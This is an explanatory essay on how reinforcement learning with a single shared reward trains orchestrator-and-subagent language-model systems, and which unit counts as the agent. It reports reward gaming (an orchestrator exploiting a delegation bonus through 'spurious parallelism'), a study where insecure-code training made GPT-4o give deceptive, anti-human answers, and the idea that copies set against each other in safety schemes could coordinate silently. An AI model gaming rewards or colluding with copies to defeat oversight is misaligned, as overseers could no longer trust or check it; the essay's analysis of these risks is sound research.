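# Parallel subagents that share one reward: which unit is the agent?

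## What is a rewarded episode with parallel subagents?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software around the model builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Many AI systems now run several copies of a model at once. One copy receives a task, splits it up and starts other copies, which work in parallel and send back what they find. Developers can train such a system by letting it finish a task, scoring the final answer and using that single score to adjust the behaviour of several copies. It is then unclear what the training shapes, or which unit in the system should be called the "agent".

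The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. Any number of copies can run from the same weights at once, each working on its own text history, made up of its instructions, its earlier outputs, and whatever its tools (such as a search engine) have returned. A *context* is one running copy together with its history. It can access only that history, so two contexts with the same weights share no knowledge of the task unless software copies text from one to the other. The *policy* is the rule, fixed by the weights, that gives the probability of each next output for a given history. Copies with the same weights therefore have the same policy, but they can behave quite differently when their histories differ. For example, the same policy produces a plan when the history opens with an instruction to plan, and search queries when it opens with an instruction to search.

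The *orchestrator* is the context that receives the task, starts the other contexts, reads their reports and gives the final answer. Papers also call it the lead, main or root agent. A *subagent* is a context that the orchestrator starts to do a subtask and report back. Engineers say that an orchestrator "asks" when it outputs a block of text and the surrounding software places that block at the top of a new context. They say that a subagent "reports" when it finishes and the software pastes its closing output into the orchestrator's history.

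Designers decide how much a subagent can see. According to Anthropic's guide *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a subagent starts without the main conversation's history and returns only its result. Other designs pass more. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three arrangements on 50 problems from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Each subagent received either a task instruction alone, the orchestrator's full history, or a selection from that history that the orchestrator had compressed. The selection scored best. Subagents with only an instruction lacked clues from earlier steps, while those with the full history had to work through a lot of irrelevant text. Fifty problems is a small sample, but the experiment shows that the orchestrator produces a subagent's view of the task. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator does this explicitly by writing a subgoal,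 a working context, a set of permitted tools and a budget for each new subagent.

### A deployed example

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working product in unusual detail. A user submits a question that needs a lot of searching. The lead agent (the orchestrator) plans an approach and saves the plan to an external memory, because the software truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be lost. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, each with its own part of the question. Every subagent searches the web in its own context, evaluates the results, refines its queries and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the reports and either starts more subagents or stops. The system then uses another context to add citations to the finished text.

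At the time of the post, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish before it went on. It could not steer them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another. Early in development, for example, three subagents were given a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, with nothing in their histories about one another's work. One looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while the other two duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

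A system with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. One of the test questions asked for all the board members of the companies in the information technology section of the S&P 500, a task that splits naturally into many small searches. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are different models, so the lead and its subagents did not share one set of weights. The system's advantage also came partly from processing more text. According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

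Most of the apparent benefit of teamwork in these figures may come from using more tokens. Anthropic itself says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Its later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, reports that they use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks and advises developers to keep the design for cases with a clear benefit. Newer models also leave less room for improvement on some tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 83.73% on BrowseComp for the best single-agent configuration and 86.57% for the multi-agent one, a gap of under three points, though this is a different test from the one behind the 90.2% figure.

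According to Anthropic, the contexts in the 2025 system worked together mostly because of prompting. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and the engineers dealt with this by rewriting the instructions. They told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules for matching the number of agents to the task, with one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Willison (2025), in the blog note *Anthropic*, reproduces part of the published prompt, which contains the instruction for the lead agent to start several subagents, typically three, at the beginning of the research.

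The post describes prompts, tools and architecture, but not joint training, in which a score for the finished report would update the lead agent and the subagents together. The engineers had another model grade finished reports from 0 to 1 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, but they present those grades as a way of evaluating the system. This does not rule out undisclosed joint training. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed the public record up to May 2026 and also found no public description of joint training for two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The clearest public case of a trained orchestrator in that survey is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi models.

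Developers seem to be moving beyond prompting alone to get agents to work together. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI wrote in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that many multi-agent set-ups rely on elaborate prompts and that this was unlikely to last. A year later the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews, summarised in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. This second-hand description is rather general and doesn't explain how a score reaches each context. OpenAI also began letting some ChatGPT Pro users send one request to several agents at once on October 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel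 Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026).

### How a score changes a model

The training method here is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the outputs in better-scoring attempts more likely and those in worse-scoring attempts less likely, and the cycle repeats with the new weights. The grader may be another model or a simple check against a known answer. It doesn't have to show the model a good solution, because the method only requires that some attempts turn out better than others.

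An attempt is "better" only relative to the score the model was expected to get. A score of 1 is no reason to change the model if it nearly always solves the task, but is worth learning from if it nearly always fails. Training software therefore subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected score, from the actual score to get the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the attempt's outputs more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction leads to a larger change. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the baseline from a second model trained to predict scores. That model is typically about as large as the first, so it adds a lot of compute and memory use.

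*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which doesn't use the second model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It subtracts that average from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread.

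Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question. Two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If seven of the eight had been right, each right attempt would have gotten only about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65, so rarer outcomes weigh more. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. *OR Else* (2026) notes in its restatement of the method that the software adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

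GRPO scores each attempt by comparing it with others, so it needs many attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with other methods. Shao and colleagues used 64 per question. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

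In the basic version of GRPO, only the final result is scored, and every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. A right answer may contain a detour or a mistake that the model later corrected, and the update makes the mistake more likely along with the rest. The method relies on the expectation that, over many attempts, helpful steps will appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a grader scores each step of the reasoning, so that a token's advantage depends on the scores from that point on.

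Those experiments involved one context per attempt, and the "group" in GRPO's name means the set of rival attempts at one question, not a team of subagents. The method can also be applied to teams, and Zhang reports that it has become the default in most of the multi-agent papers he collected. Each attempt is then a complete run of the system rather than one answer from one context.

### The example and the two claims

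Such a complete run is an *episode*, meaning everything that is scored together in training. Here that is the orchestrator's context and those of all its subagents. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives a formal version, in which an episode starts from a task. At each turn, the orchestrator receives the task and the outputs collected so far, then either calls a worker or stops. Stopping ends the episode and brings a task reward *R* between 0 and 1. Calling worker *j* brings a small negative reward, −λ*c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the cost of that worker and λ sets how much cost matters. The total reward for an episode is therefore *R* minus λ times the total cost of the calls. In this scheme, the orchestrator calls workers one after another. Running them in parallel changes the information each worker can have about the others, but the episode still has a single task reward, given at the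 end.

The rest of the argument uses a simpler case, in which λ is zero and *R* is either 0 or 1. An orchestrator is asked what year a certain bridge opened to traffic. It starts three subagents and tells the first to check a newspaper archive, the second the engineering firm's records, and the third a local history. Each works in its own context and doesn't see the others' sources or reports. The newspaper and the firm's records give 1931, but the local history gives 1932, the year of the official ceremony. The orchestrator reads the three reports and answers 1931. A grader compares this with a stored answer and scores the episode 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

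Four contexts contributed to that answer, but the grader checked only one line of text. If the system runs the task eight times and answers correctly twice, GRPO gives each successful episode an advantage of +1.73, regardless of the quality of the individual reports. The third subagent's report pointed to the wrong year on its own, but it is still part of a successful episode. When the training software applies one score to the outputs of several contexts, that score is a *shared reward*. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which context or action led to it.

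Two claims about shared rewards are worth testing. The first is that shared credit selects for cooperation between contexts, meaning that cooperation becomes more probable because episodes that contain it score better. If a clear note about the difference between an opening and a ceremony helps the orchestrator answer correctly, training should make such notes more common, even though the subagent that writes one never sees the final answer or its score.

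The second, stronger claim is that a shared reward can select for *collective goals*. A collective goal is one that best explains what the set of contexts does together, though no single context represents it. Suppose the grader took all its stored answers from one reference work, errors included. After long training, the subagents might learn to leave out certain kinds of evidence, and the orchestrator to trust certain kinds of report, so that the system reliably gave that work's answers, even where they were wrong. An observer could then predict the system best by treating agreement with the reference work as its goal, even if none of the four contexts represented that goal.

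## Why do simultaneous contexts raise a question about agency that one long context does not?

When a single context answers the bridge question, there is little doubt about which unit is the agent, because the same running copy receives the question, searches the three sources, finds that they disagree and picks a year. With an orchestrator and three subagents, the *unit of agency*, the thing to which goals, beliefs and choices properly belong, is less clear. Each context could be a separate agent, for a total of four. The orchestrator could be the only agent, using the subagents as instruments, much like a search engine. The agent could also be the whole set of contexts acting as one, or the weights, since every context here is a copy of the same trained model.

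Engineers' vocabulary doesn't settle which unit is the agent, because it applies "agent" or "agentic" to at least two of the candidates. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines an orchestrator as an agent that distributes tasks to other, specialised agents, which may come from the same model or from different ones. It also calls the complete system "agentic".

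### Two tests for an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of agency that covers groups such as companies, courts and states. List (2021) restates it in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* as three conditions that an agent must meet. It must have internal states that represent the world and serve as beliefs. It must have other internal states that motivate it by setting what it tries to bring about, and these serve as desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings based on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen meets all three conditions, and an animal, a robot or a firm can meet them too.

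To apply Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, an observer treats a thing as if it had beliefs and goals, predicts what it will do, and checks the prediction. In Dennett's words, which List quotes, an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. Physics explains a volcano better than this method does, so a volcano doesn't qualify. According to theorists of group agency, a firm does, and economists routinely model firms as rational agents that maximise profit.

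For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent, but for List it is only good evidence that the three conditions hold. An observer might be able to predict a group of contexts by ascribing a goal that nothing inside them encodes, and the two philosophers would then disagree about whether the group is an agent. List also wants the ascription to be indispensable for explaining what a group does. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, they coordinate and may share intentions, but he counts only the individuals as agents.

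It takes little to count as some kind of agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree across seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on as dust builds up has enough of these to count as a very limited agent. They also note that an organised group can consist of agents and be one itself. Several candidates may therefore count as agents at once, and it is more useful to compare what treating each one as an agent explains.

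### The candidates in the bridge episode

The subagent that searches the newspaper archive has a history containing its instruction and the pages the archive returned. Its outputs depend on both, so it has something that works like a goal and something that works like beliefs. It acts through the search tool and its report. An observer who assumes its goal is to find the opening date in the newspaper can predict that it will search for the bridge's name, try another spelling if nothing comes back, and stop once it has a date. An observer who assumes its goal is to give the user a correct answer will predict its behaviour less well, because it doesn't try to check the date against another source.

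The orchestrator passes both tests more easily. Its history contains the user's question, the plan and all three reports, and it chooses between 1931 and 1932. *InconLens* (2026) describes the orchestrator in such systems as having a global view of progress, since it assigns the subtasks, monitors them and decides whether to continue, revise the strategy or stop. In this episode, that view comes entirely from the reports. If the newspaper mentioned that only one lane opened in 1931 and the subagent left this out, the orchestrator could not take it into account. By ascribing goals to the orchestrator, we can predict fairly well what it will do with the reports, but not what they will contain.

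The whole set of contexts could also be the agent. Together the contexts hold all the evidence and do everything that produces the answer. An observer can make good predictions by assuming that the system is trying to find out when the bridge opened, but the orchestrator's plan and the subagents' instructions give the same predictions. The observer therefore doesn't need to ascribe that goal to the set, and the contexts look like the cooperating villagers. The earlier system that learns to agree with a faulty reference work is different, because a goal of agreement would predict wrong answers that none of the instructions explain. The set would then pass Dennett's test. To pass List's, it would also need states that encode the goal, perhaps spread over one context's habit of leaving out evidence and another's habit of trusting certain reports.

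The weights are a poor candidate for the thing that acts. They store general knowledge and habits that shape every context, but they stay fixed throughout the episode and do nothing until software runs them on a text. The user's question is in the contexts' histories, not in the weights. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers rejects the view that people talk to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin give his reasons in *Where is the Mind?* (2026): a model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent character fits it.

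One could reply, in favor of treating the weights as the agent, that copies of a model may share a stable character. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, against 0% for versions trained on secure code. Other researchers traced such shifts to particular directions in the model's internal activity, and could strengthen or suppress the trait by adding or subtracting along them. Training on one narrow task can therefore change the dispositions of every context that runs from the weights. For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin propose personas as further candidates for the agent, either within one running instance or across the whole model. In the bridge episode, a shared persona might explain why all four contexts write careful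 reports, but it wouldn't explain why one reads newspapers while another weighs conflicting dates.

### One context at a time, or several at once

When a long task outgrows a single context, designers have the model write a summary or a memory file that a new context starts from. The new context lacks most of what the previous one contained, but it takes over the whole task. If a lone agent searched the newspaper and then ran out of room, its next context would start with the user's question, the finding so far and the list of sources still to check. Only one context acts at a time, and it covers all the remaining work, so an observer can ascribe the same goal to every stage.

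Here the philosophical question is whether one agent persists or several follow one another. Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", roughly a system whose behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he looks for something that actually processes the inputs and produces the outputs, persists through the conversation, forms a single system, and has coherent apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones theorists ascribe to it. A piece of hardware doesn't meet these conditions, because successive steps of one conversation may run on different servers, and one server handles many conversations at once. A *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation wherever the computing happens, fits them better. But some products switch models mid-conversation,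 so Chalmers settles on a *thread*, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversational context from the one before. A chain of contexts linked by memory files is at least close to a thread, although a summary carries over less than a full transcript.

Jonathan Birch thinks that even a full transcript is not enough for a persisting mind, because only the text and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin report this view but reject it, arguing that the model also retrieves stored internal results from earlier tokens each time it predicts a new one. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links. Some of these links carry plans. For example, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found internal activity for the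 word "rabbit" before Claude had begun the line.

If the same model rereads the same transcript on another server, it rebuilds almost the same internal states. A different model builds its own and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore argue, against Chalmers, that a change of model brings a new mind even though the conversation continues. By the same reasoning, a successor that reads only a summary doesn't rebuild its predecessor's states, so it may lose any plan the predecessor formed but didn't write down.

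Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) makes a different complaint, that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversation and neglects phenomenology, or what experience is like from the inside. That is a serious gap in an account of minds, but it matters less for agency in List's sense, since his three conditions don't mention experience.

These disputes concern contexts that follow one another. Parallel subagents raise the question of how many agents there are at a single moment. Suppose the newspaper subagent has found 1931 and the local-history subagent has found 1932, and neither has reported. What does the system believe about the bridge? A single context that had read both sources would have both dates in its history and could act on the conflict. In the parallel episode, the two dates are in separate histories, and the orchestrator's history contains neither.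 Until the software pastes both reports into the orchestrator's history, no context represents the conflict, so none can act on it.

Dividing the task has a similar effect on goals. A successor in a chain can see that a source is irrelevant and drop it, but a subagent with one piece of the task often can't tell whether its piece matters or whether another context is already doing the same work. Anthropic's subagents duplicated work in this way when searching for information on semiconductors. The orchestrator can correct this only once it has the subagents' reports.

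The contrast is a matter of degree, because a bad summary can lose half the task, and designers can give parallel contexts a common notebook. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a post on AI safety, suggests that people might sometimes treat all the contexts that have access to the same memory bank as a single AI, since they have common knowledge to draw on and can more easily share plans. Subagents that recorded each date in a notebook as they found it could discover the conflict before reporting.

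### The Pando comparison

Jan Kulveit (2025) compares AI systems with plants in *The Pando Problem*. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. It can be counted as many trees, because felling one trunk leaves the others standing, or as a single organism, because the trunks share their roots. Kulveit thinks AI systems are often at least as hard to count. The individual could be one conversation, everything that runs from one model, a family of successive models, or a character that developers reproduce on different weights. He even includes a loose collective of all the leading AIs, because developers train them in similar ways.

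Kulveit thinks that people who assume AIs are humanlike individuals may overestimate how stable and coherent an AI's goals are, or make the opposite mistake and miss cooperation between instances that look separate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence with each other. A real fight is hard because each side has too much information about the other. Safety schemes that set AIs against each other could have a similar problem if the supposed opponents are in some relevant sense one player.

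The toothpick case applies only partly to subagents. One brain has information about both hands, whereas the newspaper subagent's only information about the local-history subagent is what its instruction contains. The two subagents do share a policy. Kulveit argues that systems similar in this way may be able to coordinate without messages, because a system that predicts what others like it will do can take the prediction as a reason to do the same. He offers no experiment in support, but guesses that researchers could already test some of these abilities.

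One reader of Kulveit's post objected that the parts of an agentic system leave notes and instructions for later instances, may run on different models and can coordinate openly, which makes the whole more like an organisation than like any of the candidates on Kulveit's list. Another reader posted a comment, written by Claude from the reader's own notes, suggesting that training models to call copies of themselves for subtasks would encourage each copy to act as "part of a larger agent". The comment presents this as a guess, but it is close to the claim that shared credit selects for cooperation. Kulveit advises checking whether a conclusion about safety still holds if we change what counts as the individual, and working towards a better theory of agency, perhaps a hierarchical or collective one.

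### Four hard cases

*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* treats shared weights, text, internal activations, memory and reward as separate senses in which two AIs may be the same. Most of these occur together in a single long context, but designers of parallel systems can combine them in almost any way, which makes some arrangements harder to classify than the bridge episode.

Some subagents are *forks*, which start with the orchestrator's full history followed by a new instruction. Forks on the same weights have the same text and internal states up to the split, apart from small numerical differences if the hardware recomputes those states. They inherit the user's question and the plan, including anything in the plan that the orchestrator hadn't written down. If the software instead puts the new instruction at the beginning, the model has to reprocess everything after it,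 and the forks no longer share those activations with the orchestrator.

A fork is the subagent most like a successor in a chain, since any fork could finish the whole task if the others failed. But several forks act at once. Beckmann and Butlin allow that one instance might survive a move between servers, because the new server rebuilds the old one's states. That reasoning is hard to extend to three forks that end up with different dates for the same event. They are more like several agents with a common past and goal.

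A subagent with a short brief has far less in common with the orchestrator. Its brief might be to find the year that a local history gives for the bridge, with no mention of other sources or of the user's interest in traffic rather than ceremonies. The subagent can do this job perfectly by reporting 1932. One could call it an agent with a narrow goal or an instrument of the orchestrator, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

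Sharing weights does little to settle whether simultaneous contexts are one agent. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) observes that designs with an orchestrator and subagents often use one model in several roles that differ only by prompt or light fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training). *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two contexts of one model that solve different parts of a mathematics problem, where training rewards both if the combined solution is right. The contexts share weights and a reward but not text or activations, so whether they count as one AI or two depends on whether we judge them by their reward or by what each can know.

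When subagents run on different weights from the orchestrator, as in Anthropic's combination of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, no single set of weights can be the agent. But the orchestrator still plans, the subagents still search, and an observer would predict the episode in much the same way, so whatever joint agency the group has doesn't require shared weights. Shared weights may still help with coordination. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* suggests that models with a common training history might have similar goals and internal concepts, which would make it easier for them to settle on the same signals.

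Birch treats the involvement of several models in one conversation as a reason to deny that a continuous mind lies behind the character the user meets. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. But they discuss characters in conversation with people, and a team of search subagents doesn't have to present a single character until the orchestrator writes the answer.

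Finally, the orchestrator may be an ordinary computer program. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) uses software called magelab. The user lists each agent's model, role, tools, connections and initial tasks in a configuration file, and a program delivers those tasks, passes messages between the agents and wakes idle agents when something new arrives. The run ends when every queue is empty or a set limit is reached. The agents work towards a shared goal, but the program can run by tracking queues and messages, without representing what a good result would be. Because an engineer can predict the program from its code, ascribing goals to it adds nothing, so it is not a candidate for the agent that pursues the task.

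If each subagent's instructions state the shared goal and the subagents can message one another, their individual goals may still explain most of what happens. But suppose a program sends short briefs to three subagents, collects a year from each and prints the most common one. If two of them return 1931, the program prints 1931, even though no subagent has weighed the evidence or even received the user's question. Only the three subagents and the voting rule together produce the answer. This is still not group agency by List's standard, because counting the votes explains the result without any group goal. When a group votes on several connected questions, however, it may hold a judgment that none of its members holds, according to formal results that List cites from his work with Pettit.

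## Which contexts does training actually update?

The bridge episode ends with one score and four contexts. Training software can apply the score to the outputs of all four contexts or only to the orchestrator's, and it can update one set of weights or several. Most papers on parallel subagents describe a lead agent, a batch of helpers and a reward for the final answer, but they differ in which outputs they train on and how many sets of weights they update.

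The update skips any text that software pasted into the orchestrator's history, such as search results and subagents' reports. Engineers call this *masking*. Developers can also leave the subagents' own contexts out of the update and run the subagents on a fixed copy of the weights. The policy of these *frozen* subagents doesn't change in response to the score, even though their reports affect the score.

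### Agent Swarm trains only the orchestrator

The best-known trained swarm, which Moonshot AI released with its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026, uses frozen subagents. According to the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles or workflow fixed in advance.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes *parallel-agent reinforcement learning* (PARL), which trains the orchestrator but not the subagents. The subagents run on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The software treats the subagents' reports as observations from the environment, like search engine output. To save compute, Moonshot started with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

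Moonshot did not train the orchestrator and its subagents together, partly to avoid the problem of assigning credit between them. Joint training can also be unstable, because each context learns to work with partners whose behaviour will change at the next update.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(perf)

The last term scores the result of the task. The other two are bonuses, one for starting subagents and one for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses, and Moonshot gradually reduces both to zero during training.

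The bonus for starting subagents addresses *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing all the work itself. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate may score worse with subagents than without them. Training would then make delegation rarer before the orchestrator learned to do it well. But the orchestrator can easily exploit this bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which *Kimi K2.5* calls *spurious parallelism*. The bonus for finished subtasks counters this by favouring subtasks that subagents can complete. The orchestrator could presumably still collect that bonus by handing out trivial work, which is a good reason to phase it out too.

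Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ start at 0.1 and each bonus can be at most 1. An orchestrator that finds the bridge's opening year by itself gets a reward of 1. One that starts three subagents, all of which finish, gets up to 1.2 for the same answer. Once λ₁ and λ₂ reach zero, both get 1, and delegating increases the expected reward only if it makes a right answer more likely.

PARL's update subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight episodes are right and the bonuses are zero, the orchestrator's tokens get an advantage of +0.75 in the right episodes and −0.25 in the wrong ones. The subagents' tokens get no advantage, because they aren't part of the update.

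Moonshot also limits how long an episode may take, which it measures in *critical steps*. It divides the episode into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, and any subagents that it starts run in parallel. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps in stage *t* + steps of the slowest subagent in stage *t*)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 9 steps, and then one more step to answer. The episode has 21 total steps but only 1 + 9 + 1 = 11 critical steps. Adding a fourth subagent that needs 5 steps would raise the total to 26 but leave the critical steps at 11. Splitting the 9-step job between two subagents that need 5 and 4 steps would cut the critical steps to 8. A limit on critical steps therefore encourages splitting the longest job, since adding subagents alongside it saves no critical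 steps.

The training tasks also favor parallel work. Moonshot wrote prompts that call for many independent searches or for reading many documents, so that a single agent would run out of steps. The prompts don't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. During training, both accuracy and the average number of parallel subagents rose.

On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for large tables of facts, the swarm scored 79.0% on item-level F1, against 72.8% for a single agent. Item-level F1 combines the share of reported entries that are right with the share of required entries that were found. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest speedup at the highest target scores. On BrowseComp it scored 78.4%, against 60.6% for a single agent. However, a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's improvement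 may come from keeping each context short. These results all compare a swarm with a single agent. To measure what PARL itself adds, Moonshot would have to compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that had the same subagents.

Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm to up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps in Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* credits PARL with extending the model to multi-agent work. K2.6 also came with a research preview called Claw Groups, which Zhang describes as coordination across vendors. Moonshot can't update another company's weights, so agents from other vendors would remain part of the environment.

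The frozen design is well documented for K2.5 and likely for K2.6, but whether Kimi K3 was trained with it is an open question. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* says that K3 now powers the product and sums up the method as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach", but it doesn't specify whether K3 itself was trained this way. At K3's launch, *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* listed the training data and methods as undisclosed and noted that Moonshot had promised a technical report.

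Academic groups freeze subagents too. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits a long document into chunks and gives each chunk to its own subagent. The lead agent never receives the document. It sends the same query to all the subagents, collects the evidence they find and decides what to ask next. Training updates only the lead agent, because finding one piece of evidence in a short passage is easy enough for an off-the-shelf model. With a 4-billion-parameter lead agent, the system averaged 84.6% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, compared with 78.9% for the best method that read the chunks in order.

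Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also train only the orchestrator in *E³-ORCH*, but they assign credit to its individual decisions. They return to an earlier decision, keep the history up to that point, sample a different plan and rerun the rest of the episode. Because the branches share a history, comparing them shows more clearly what that decision contributed. The trained orchestrator also worked with subagents introduced only at evaluation, so its skill didn't depend on one particular set of subagents.

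### WideSeek-R1 trains one model in every role

The bridge example assumed that the advantage reaches all four contexts. In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the advantage does reach every context. One 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both the lead agent and the subagents. The lead agent can only start subagents, up to ten at a time, and waits for all of them to finish. The subagents can search and open pages, but they can't start other subagents, because Xu and colleagues found that deeper nesting severely destabilised training.

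The reward depends mainly on whether the final table matches the correct one. Xu and colleagues sample a group of episodes for the same question and compute each episode's advantage as in GRPO. They give this advantage to every token generated in any of the episode's contexts. In a successful bridge episode, the report of 1932 would get the same advantage as the answer of 1931.

Giving every context the same advantage raises the question of how much each episode should count. Suppose two episodes both succeed, one with three subagents and one with nine. Including the lead agents, they have four and ten contexts. If every context in the batch counted equally, the larger episode would have 2.5 times as much influence on the weights, although its answer was no better. Xu and colleagues therefore average over the contexts in each episode:

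contribution of an episode = (1 / number of contexts) × Σ (average over the tokens of each context)

Both episodes now have the same total influence. Each context accounts for a quarter of it in the smaller episode and a tenth in the larger one. Within an episode, a short report counts as much as a long one, because the software first averages over the tokens of each context.

According to Xu and colleagues, this reduces a common failure in which the lead agent keeps starting subagents without improving the answer. One reason may be that when both episodes succeed, the lead agent's outputs get a weight of 1/4 in the smaller episode and 1/10 in the larger, so training reinforces the smaller team's plan more strongly. The drawback is that when both episodes fail, training also corrects the lead agent less strongly in the episode with nine subagents.

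The trained system reached an item F1 of 40.0% on WideSearch, against 31.2% for the same set-up with the untrained model. That is close to the 41.3% of DeepSeek-R1, a single agent with nearly 170 times as many parameters, although the smaller system's overall success rate was only 0.4%. Xu and colleagues also trained a single agent on the same data, which scored 28.1%, against 20.1% for the untrained model working alone. Training therefore added 8.8 points to the team's score and 8.0 to the single agent's, so most of the gain may come from better searching and reasoning, which help with or without a team.

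A test with different numbers of subagents gives somewhat better evidence of learned coordination. The untrained system got worse when the number of parallel subagents rose to ten, probably because the lead agent couldn't handle conflicting reports. The trained system kept improving with more subagents, up to ten. Better reports from individual subagents could also explain part of this difference.

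Xu and colleagues then ran the trained model in one role and the original model in the other. Using the trained model in either role alone improved item F1 by a similar amount, and using it in both worked best. Training had therefore changed how the model behaves as a subagent. But every context contributed to updating the same weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that change came from the subagents' own tokens or from the lead agent's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a bad plan can't be distinguished from a badly executed search using a single outcome score.

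### M-GRPO trains separate models

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train both the main agent and the subagent but keep their weights separate. They argue that planning and searching involve such different histories and actions that a shared model may hold back specialisation. In their method, M-GRPO, both agents start from Qwen3-30B-A3B, then train on separate clusters, so their weights diverge. The main agent can call the subagent several times in one episode, and each call produces a separate subagent context.

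The two models also get different rewards. The main agent gets nothing if its output has the wrong format. Otherwise its reward is

0.1 × format + 0.9 × correctness of the final answer.

A subagent call also gets nothing for a wrong format, and otherwise gets

0.1 × format + 0.4 × correctness of the final answer + 0.5 × quality of the subtask.

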